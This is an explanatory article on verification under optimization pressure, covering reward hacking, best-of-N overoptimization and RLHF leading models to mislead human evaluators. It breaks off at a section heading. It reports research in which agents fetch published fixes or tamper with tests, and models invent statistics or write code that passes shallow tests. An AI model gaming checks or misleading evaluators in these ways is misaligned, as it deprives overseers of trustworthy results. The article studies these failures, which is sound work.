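# Verification Under Adversarial Optimization and the Obfuscated Arguments Problem

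## When checking is easier than producing, and why the source of the output matters

Verification means deciding whether an answer, proof, program or plan is correct. It has become central to artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on the results of automatic checks, and because people who delegate work to those systems need to tell good results from bad ones without redoing the work. Both practices rely on the idea that checking work usually takes less effort than producing it. This is true of many tasks, but most of the experience behind it comes from work whose makers were trying to do the job. Verification is harder under adversarial optimization, where some process has selected the work, or trained the system that produced it, to pass the check.

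A checker is any person, program or model that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as an examiner, a suite of software tests or a language model that grades answers. The checking advantage is how much less effort it takes to judge an output reliably than to produce a correct one. The definition requires reliability because anyone can judge with little effort by guessing. A checker can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. The false acceptance rate, which machine-learning papers usually call the "false positive rate", is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. To measure it, experimenters must know the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict, and withhold it from the checker. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favours outputs that score well with the checker. An honest author who submits a single draft applies almost none. Drawing many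 drafts and keeping the one with the highest score applies some, and training a model on the checker's verdicts for hundreds of steps can apply much more.

### The intuition from NP problems

Much of the confidence in checking comes from puzzles and the mathematics that describes them. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of Sudoku and crosswords, which take a long time to fill in and almost none to check. He also cites websites such as Instagram, which engineers need years to build and any user can try out quickly. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes a more extreme gap. Given the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers, confirming a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, while finding the pair is practically impossible. Much of the internet's encryption depends on that difference.

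Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea precise with the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that an algorithm can check in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For example, the certificate that a Sudoku grid has a solution is the completed grid. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomially many steps without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable certificates cannot be solved quickly. People who say that verification is easier than generation often have this conjecture in mind.

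The definition makes the checker's job easier by supplying a certificate with the answer and requiring the checker to confirm only "yes" answers. It does not guarantee a short proof that a grid has no solution or that a plan contains no harmful step. Where the definition does apply, the false acceptance rate is zero for every source of outputs. For example, a completed Sudoku grid that satisfies every rule is a solution, however it was produced and whatever its maker intended.

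### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argues that the intuition that checking is easier than producing rests on a biased sample. NP problems are by definition the ones with easily checked solutions, so experience with them supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

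Prime numbers are a milder example of the same thing. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone given only the product has no known practical way, short of factoring it, to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the producer also provides the factors, the check is quick, so whether producing or checking is easier depends on what the producer provides.

One commenter replied to Wentworth that most people's confidence that checking is easier than producing comes from everyday work and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can see that software is useful without being able to write it. The commenter argued that the halting example compares an easy case for the producer with a borderline case for the checker, and that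 a pile of sand could illustrate the same thing. Someone who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can make it twelve inches tall. A checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But the checker can ask for a taller pile, just as someone who receives an inscrutable program can ask for one that is obvious.

Sending doubtful work back mainly wastes effort, since some of it is correct. The policy fails when the checker does not realise that a case is doubtful, and a rejoinder in Wentworth's defence relied on this point. Checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, perhaps only an implicit one, because the checker must then handle any input. The adversary looks for inputs that fool both the checking procedure and the person who runs it, and these inputs need not look doubtful.

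Part of the remaining disagreement is about how reliable checking needs to be. Reviewers manage because nobody expects them to find every mistake. The reply to the first commenter was that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried the death penalty. The first commenter answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may well be enough for a contractor with a reputation to lose, but it is less reassuring when a training process makes many thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever gets past the check.

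Another participant proposed splitting the dispute into two claims, both probably true: doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. The halting problem illustrates only the first. A reply drawing on complexity theory narrowed the counterexample further. For a fixed question, and with a free choice of what counts as a proof, checking can never be harder than producing, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the producer's algorithm. That is correct, but rerunning the algorithm saves the checker no work.

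The ease of confirming what someone else has found matters most directly for supervising AI. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of a specific one. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* builds a research principle on this difference. If a language model writes an entire code base, human reviewers will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points out possible bugs, the reviewers only have to decide whether each one is real, which is much easier. This can show that the code is faulty, but not that it is free of bugs, however many are found and repaired. It also requires someone to point to a flaw, and in an obfuscated argument neither side can locate the few flawed steps.

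The commenter who had defended everyday checking asked for software examples of flaws that stay hard to confirm even after someone names them. The commenter reported that entries from the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once someone pointed out the trick. The reply was that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so the lack of them proves little about how common such flaws are. This is less of a worry in software than in most fields, because a person who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. Claims about history, strategy or long-term safety allow no such demonstration, so the worry is greater there.

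In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his differences with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a single belief about how easy checking is. His best guess is that Christiano considers checking generally easy and therefore thinks it makes sense to delegate alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth thinks that most of the goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways he did not know to look for when he bought them. A commenter objected that the two men are comparing different things. Wentworth's claim is that producing one simple thing is easier than checking all possible things, while the claim on Christiano's side is that, in many important conditions, checking something is easier than producing something equally complex. Both claims can be true, and anyone who delegates work to an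 AI system has to know which one applies.

The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* also explains why checking can be harder than producing. A producer can stick to methods they understand, but a checker has to deal with whatever they receive. Suppose a developer outsources part of an app and gets back a large amount of C code. The code may contain constructions the developer would never have used, and the developer has to establish both that it does what it should and that it has no security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove that a program meets a written specification, are advertised as helping with both. In practice, writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code, or more, and an expert in software security would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof. Even if the contractor is honest, an unfamiliar style is enough to make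 checking the code no easier than writing it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Training can supply the adversary in these arguments even when no one means harm. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. In the form now common for reasoning models, the reward is a checker's verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual procedure. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts one response in four, the average is 0.25, the accepted response scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make text like the accepted response more probable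 and text like the rejected ones less so. This calculation uses only the checker's verdicts, regardless of whether the accepted response was right. A model is reward hacking when it gains reward by exploiting the checker's errors instead of doing the task. This doesn't require intent, only that some wrong outputs pass and that training makes them more frequent.

Errors do not always have this effect. Suppose a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong responses and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, and its errors are random. A correct response then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, which gives correct responses an advantage of *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%, the advantage is 0.85. As long as *J* is positive, training on average moves the model in the right direction, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to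 72% on a mathematics benchmark when experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Other models did less well under this noise, and random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. But a model can't learn to trigger random errors, whereas it can learn to trigger systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response such as its format or a keyword.

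### Honest work, accidents and outputs shaped by the check

An output that reaches a checker may be honest work from a producer who tried to do the task and succeeded, an accidental error from one who tried and failed, or the result of selection or training to pass the check. Selection or training of this kind favours any output the checker accepts, whether or not it is correct.

Correct outputs give no information about a checker's false acceptance rate, since a checker that accepts everything would handle them perfectly. Accidental errors do provide an estimate, but it is an average over a particular population of wrong outputs. Let *a(w)* be the probability that the checker accepts a particular wrong output *w*, and let *q(w)* be the share of wrong outputs that are *w*. The false acceptance rate is the sum of *q(w)* × *a(w)* over all wrong outputs, so it depends on the source, which determines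 *q(w)*, as well as on the checker, which determines *a(w)*. When errors are accidental, *q(w)* reflects which parts of the task are difficult. Optimization shifts *q(w)* towards the outputs for which *a(w)* is high.

Suppose a checker recognises nine kinds of mistake and always misses a tenth kind. If all ten are equally common, its false acceptance rate is 10%. If training continues until nine in ten wrong outputs contain the mistake it misses, the rate is 90%, although the checker has not changed.

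The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, draws a similar distinction for coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software on their own. The agents earn reward when their repair passes a set of tests. The team treats wrong repairs that pass because the tests cover too little as passive errors. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent exploits a shortcut, such as fetching the published fix from the internet. During training runs of one Qwen model, agents retrieved such solutions in about 4% of attempts, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that tampered with the testing software passed less often than average. The team then added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that watched how the agent worked. Across three versions of a standard benchmark, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the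 rate of clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The Qwen Team concludes that, contrary to the old intuition, checking a coding agent's work is now harder than producing it, and that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. Its results support only the narrower claim that passing the tests had stopped being good evidence of an honest repair, and that a checker with access to every step of the agent's work made up for much of that loss.

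### What training does to a measured error rate

Even accidental errors differ from one producer to another. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, though neither had been trained against the checker. Weak models tend to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often carry an early mistake through a consistent chain of reasoning, so the result reads like a correct solution. Strong models also make fewer mistakes, so most of what a checker accepts from them may still be right. But a checker's error rate on one model's accidental mistakes is a poor guide to its error rate on another's.

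Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tracked the false acceptance rate during training. They added known errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small language models on its verdicts, while the unmodified checker recorded which answers were actually correct. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that also accepted answers close to the right one did more damage. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. After that, almost every response earned the reward, so rewards barely differed from the group average and learning stalled.

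When a checker accepted any response containing a certain word, the effect of training depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model began its responses with the word and went on reasoning mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", it learned to write something resembling computer code and present an arbitrary number as the code's output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the exact checker. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether responses containing the trigger word are more or less accurate than the average response to the same question. If a trigger is common at the start of training and appears in worse responses, rewarding it teaches the model to give worse answers. If a common trigger appears in better responses, accuracy stalls at a mediocre level but does not collapse. Rare triggers that appear in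 worse responses tend to disappear before they do harm.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how badly the trained models would turn out. When the experimenters halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, keeping only those above or only those below the right answer, the checker made fewer false acceptances at first, but the trained models ended up worse. A one-sided range seems to push the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

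These errors were artificial, and the evidence from ordinary checkers is less uniform. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a language model to be a better checker of mathematical answers. It scored better on fixed test data, but after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning its rewards diverged from actual correctness, while a different type of checker remained reliable throughout. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical training runs collapsed, mostly because the model happened to produce empty responses that its judge accepted. They also report a counterexample by Zhang, in which software tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the reward, but those programs did not become more common over 800 steps. A checker's blind spot does harm only if the model can reach it often enough for training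 to reinforce it. Nearly all published error rates come from fixed collections of outputs, and few studies have directly measured how an ordinary checker's error rate changes during training.

### The same checker before and after

A small calculation shows how much the false acceptance rate matters. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose optimization then raises the acceptance rate for wrong outputs to 90% and changes nothing else.

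| | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| All outputs accepted | 525 | 925 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | about 90% | about 51% |

Before optimization, a user who relies on the checker is right about nine times in ten. Afterwards, that user does barely better than one who picks outputs blindly and is right half the time. Real training usually also changes the share of correct outputs, often for the better, but the example holds that share constant to isolate this effect.

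A developer who sees only the verdicts would take this for success, because the acceptance rate has risen from 52.5% to 92.5%. Real improvement could produce the same rate. If the checker still accepted only 10% of wrong outputs, a 92.5% acceptance rate would mean that about 97% of all outputs were correct. V and Gandhudi (2026) point out in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that outside mathematics and code, nobody measures how far the checker departs from the true objective, so a reward that rises through hacking looks the same as one that rises through real improvement. They built tasks for which an exact checker exists, degraded that checker in seven realistic ways, and trained against each degraded version while the exact one scored every output. They could predict what kind of failure a full run would produce by auditing the degraded checker and doing a short trial run. The audit examined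 which outputs the checker wrongly prefers and in which direction it errs, which an average error rate doesn't show. It also required ground truth, which is hard to obtain or missing in most fields where people would like to use AI checkers.

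## Choosing the best of many outputs with an imperfect checker

The simplest form of optimization pressure is to draw many outputs from an unchanged model and keep one that a checker rates highly. The model never receives the checker's verdicts, but the checker is more likely to have overrated the selected output than a random one. Developers use this method to choose answers and programs, and researchers have also applied it to arguments in AI debates and to candidate AI models.

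### Resampling until an output passes

The simplest policy is to keep drawing until the checker accepts something, then submit it. Suppose a share *p* of the model's outputs is correct, and the checker accepts a share *t* of correct outputs and a share *f* of wrong ones, so that *f* is its false acceptance rate. Any single draw is correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. An accepted output is therefore correct with probability

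*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This formula does not depend on the number of draws. More draws make it more likely that an output passes, but they don't improve the odds that a passing output is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer within *N* draws as the fraction above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the chance that a single draw passes.

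Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of outputs are correct, about 69% of accepted outputs are correct (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045)). If only 0.1% of outputs are correct, that share falls to about 2%. On this harder task, the user gets an accepted answer after about 20 draws on average, although only about 1 in 1,000 draws is correct.

| Maximum draws | 10% correct, perfect checker | 10% correct, *f* = 5% | 0.1% correct, perfect checker | 0.1% correct, *f* = 5% |
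|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 69% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 69% | 63% | 2.0% |

Answers accepted by the same checker are least likely to be correct when correct answers are rare, which is also when resampling looks most attractive. For even half of the accepted answers on the harder task to be correct, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can never reduce the success probability by more than *N* × *f*, so with few draws the checker performs almost as well as a perfect one.

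If *f* is zero, there is no ceiling, and the only problem is the computation needed to find a correct output. A perfect checker that can judge unfinished outputs removes much of that computation. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, consider a generator that picks each bit of a string at random when only the all-zeros string is correct. For 20 bits, finding that string takes an average of about 21 million generation steps if the checker judges only complete strings, and 40 if it checks after every bit.

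### The ceiling in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated sampling can improve accuracy on code when the checker is imperfect. They used the standard tests for HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were actually correct. Many weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

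The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts, even though each draw is independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few draws. In the tasks that remain, *p* is low and the search is more likely to end with a false acceptance than with a correct program.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had more false positives, measured as the share of passing programs that were wrong. Iyengar measured *f*, the share of wrong programs that passed, and found that it rose with ability across 17 models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both hold because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. For example, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, then by the formula about 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be right, compared with about 97% of GPT-4o's.

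Asking the checker again or adding more checkers lowers *f* only if their errors differ. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, with each verdict from a language model picked at random from a pool of eight. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% with a single verdict, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%, and overall success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, so the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

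### Why the winner's error grows

Many checkers return a score instead of a verdict. A common example is a reward model, a language model trained on people's preferences to predict how much they would like an output. The usual policy is then to draw *N* outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-*N*.

A checker's score for an output is the output's true quality plus some error. An output can score highest because it is good, because the checker overrates it, or both. The winner's error is therefore above average, on average, even if the checker's errors average zero over all outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Adding candidates raises both the winner's expected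 score and its expected error.

The harm from this depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical output is then quality and half is error. Each half is about 1.1 standard deviations for *N* = 10, 1.8 for *N* = 100 and 2.3 for *N* = 1,000. The score overstates the improvement, but average quality keeps rising as *N* grows.

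Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can remove the gain altogether. Suppose the checker scores 99.9% of outputs at exactly their true quality and gives the other 0.1% a bonus unrelated to quality. The bonuses are so large and so uneven that whenever the pool contains any, the output with the largest bonus wins. As *N* grows, the winning score keeps rising, but the winner's expected quality rises only from about 1.5 for *N* = 10 to 2.3 for *N* = 100, then falls to 1.2 for *N* = 1,000 and to practically zero for *N* = 10,000, no better than a random draw.

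With enough candidates, only the checker's accuracy on the answers it scores highest matters. Iyengar found this with Weaver, a score that combines many weaker checkers. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with roughly 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On the science questions, it gave about 43%, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

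### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of this effect. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as its measure of true quality. This "gold" model labelled the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

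They measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For best-of-N it equals log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-N
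- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α means more gain from selection, and a larger β means that over-selection cancels that gain sooner. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose the curve's form using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000.

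Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its outputs were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce such a peak. They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may come to favour answers that are far too long. Their gold scorer was itself a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a checker deliberately and warned against extrapolating to stronger ones.

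### What later work confirmed and changed

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences.

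Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one for a model in which quality is normally distributed. The gain in true quality grows at most like the square root of the KL divergence, *K*, or the square root of log *M*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The second limit holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs, so they can't support a choice better than the best of those outputs.

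They tested this with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed the square root of log *M* closely, although for the smallest proxy log *M* itself fitted about as well. Under either fit, the peak gain rises slowly as comparisons are added. Under the square-root rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The rule also suggests when to stop adding candidates. For best-of-N, *K* is roughly log *N*, so the useful number of candidates grows with the data, at a rate somewhere between the square root of *M* and *M* itself.

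In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bounded how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy in the worst case. The bound has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The other grows like √*N* times the checker's typical error, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain an output that the checker badly overrates. Best-of-N can balance the two only through the choice of *N*.

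### Algorithms that limit selection

Huang, Block and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which draws *N* outputs, computes a threshold from their scores, and accepts an output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A caution parameter caps how much more likely any output can become than it was under the original model. An extremely rare output therefore stays rare, however high its score, so for a fixed value of this parameter the performance guarantee holds no matter how large *N* becomes.

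The researchers tested the two methods on grade-school math problems with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and a budget of 8,192 draws. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a single draw, with the caution parameter at its best setting.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
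| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than not selecting. With the two strongest, it still helped substantially at 8,192 candidates, and being more cautious in selection brought no further improvement. Across all the tasks, many of the differences between methods were too small to be statistically reliable.

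In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the case against best-of-N depends partly on how performance is measured. Huang, Block and colleagues measured average true reward, which nobody observes when people only report which of two outputs they prefer. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, the chance that the selected output beats a fresh draw from the same model. If the checker ranks typical pairs of outputs well, best-of-N with a well-chosen *N* is optimal by this measure, while InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. But best-of-N still deteriorates when *N* is too large, so they also propose a variant that penalises unlikely outputs, and prove that its performance does not decay with *N*.

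Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-N but tune *N* to maximise true quality. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both the checker's score and the true quality, and it converts the scores to percentiles. The highest-scoring of *N* draws falls at percentile *u* with probability density *Nu*^(*N*−1), so the algorithm can calculate the expected true quality for any *N* from that one sample and choose the *N* that maximises it. They also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks at random but favours higher scores. In a test where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of outputs, the tuned softer version gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 or more candidates.

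HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem holds if quality rises with the score and then falls, but this isn't true of every checker. If all the bonuses in the earlier example were the same size, the winner's quality would fall as the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 candidates, then recover in larger pools. A pool of 100,000 would contain about 100 outputs with the bonus, and the best of them would win.

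Reinforcement learning can limit optimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that such a penalty does not prevent reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed. Collecting new human labels during training and fitting a new reward model to them looks more promising. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into *k* such rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score.

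### Where to stop

Moderate selection still helps in these examples, and the practical disagreement is about how many candidates to draw. In the first table, where the checker accepts one wrong answer in 20, drawing ten answers instead of one raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 55%. Even the checker with heavy-tailed errors improves quality up to about 100 candidates.

The point at which to stop sampling depends on how often the model is right, how often the checker accepts wrong outputs, how much harm a wrong output does and how large the checker's rarest errors are. It can differ between prompts, and Huang, Block and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know for a particular one. How strict the checker should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repairs software, with a language model checking its repairs. When the agent had only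 one attempt, discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good repairs and the agent had no others to use. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold helped.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the quantities it needs from a small pilot with known answers, then chooses the models, the number of draws and the amount of checking. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The pilot has to be repeated for each new generator because the checker's false acceptance rate depends on the generator.

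Without known answers, a developer cannot tell from a rising score when to stop. A modest number of labels may not help either, because the outputs that matter are the rare ones that get chosen from large pools. In the example with uneven bonuses, a developer who checks 300 ordinary outputs against the truth has a 74% chance of finding no error.

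## Human evaluators judging models trained for their approval

Developers who don't trust an automatic score usually rely on human judgement instead. Human judgements also supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making language models more helpful. Raters judge or compare a model's outputs, and a reward model fitted to their judgements then scores outputs during training. If raters miss certain kinds of error, the reward model may learn to miss them too, and training could then raise the human false acceptance rate.

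### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by asking people to judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In a reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct, during which they could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

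The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Ground truth came from panels of readers without time limits for the reading task, and from full test suites averaging 34 tests per problem for the programming task.

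| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain why the rates rose. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case. The evaluators also didn't try less hard, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

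The time limit is a more serious objection, especially for the reading task. Three minutes is enough to read perhaps a fifth of such a passage. The evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and after training against the task-specific reward model they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The reading results therefore describe people who mostly could not check what they were judging. Wen and colleagues point out that the anonymous users whose ratings companies collect may spend only about a minute on each. But they did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise, so their data don't show how an expert with more time would have done. The programming result is less open to this objection because those evaluators could run the code and began with a much lower error rate.

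### How misleading outputs arise without an instruction to mislead

The model invented evidence before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. It also quoted the passage selectively. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might defend one option at the start and the other by the end. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their causal errors were harder to notice.

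Training changed wrong programs in a similar way. They had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer functions and a more tangled structure, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests instead.

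Nobody instructed the model to deceive or gave it examples of deception, but misleading programs still arose in the programming task. A pilot study had shown that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. The reward for passing the two easiest tests therefore matched a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A program that works on simple inputs but fails on difficult ones earns the full reward, so training makes such programs more common, and people who test only simple inputs accept them. In the reading task, people who can't consult the whole passage tend to favour arguments that sound well supported, and a reward model fitted to their judgements can learn the same preference.

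Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness to check whether the flawed reward was responsible. Correctness rose in these models, and the false acceptance rate increased much less. They then tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing as a side effect of training.

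### The dispute over the reading experiment

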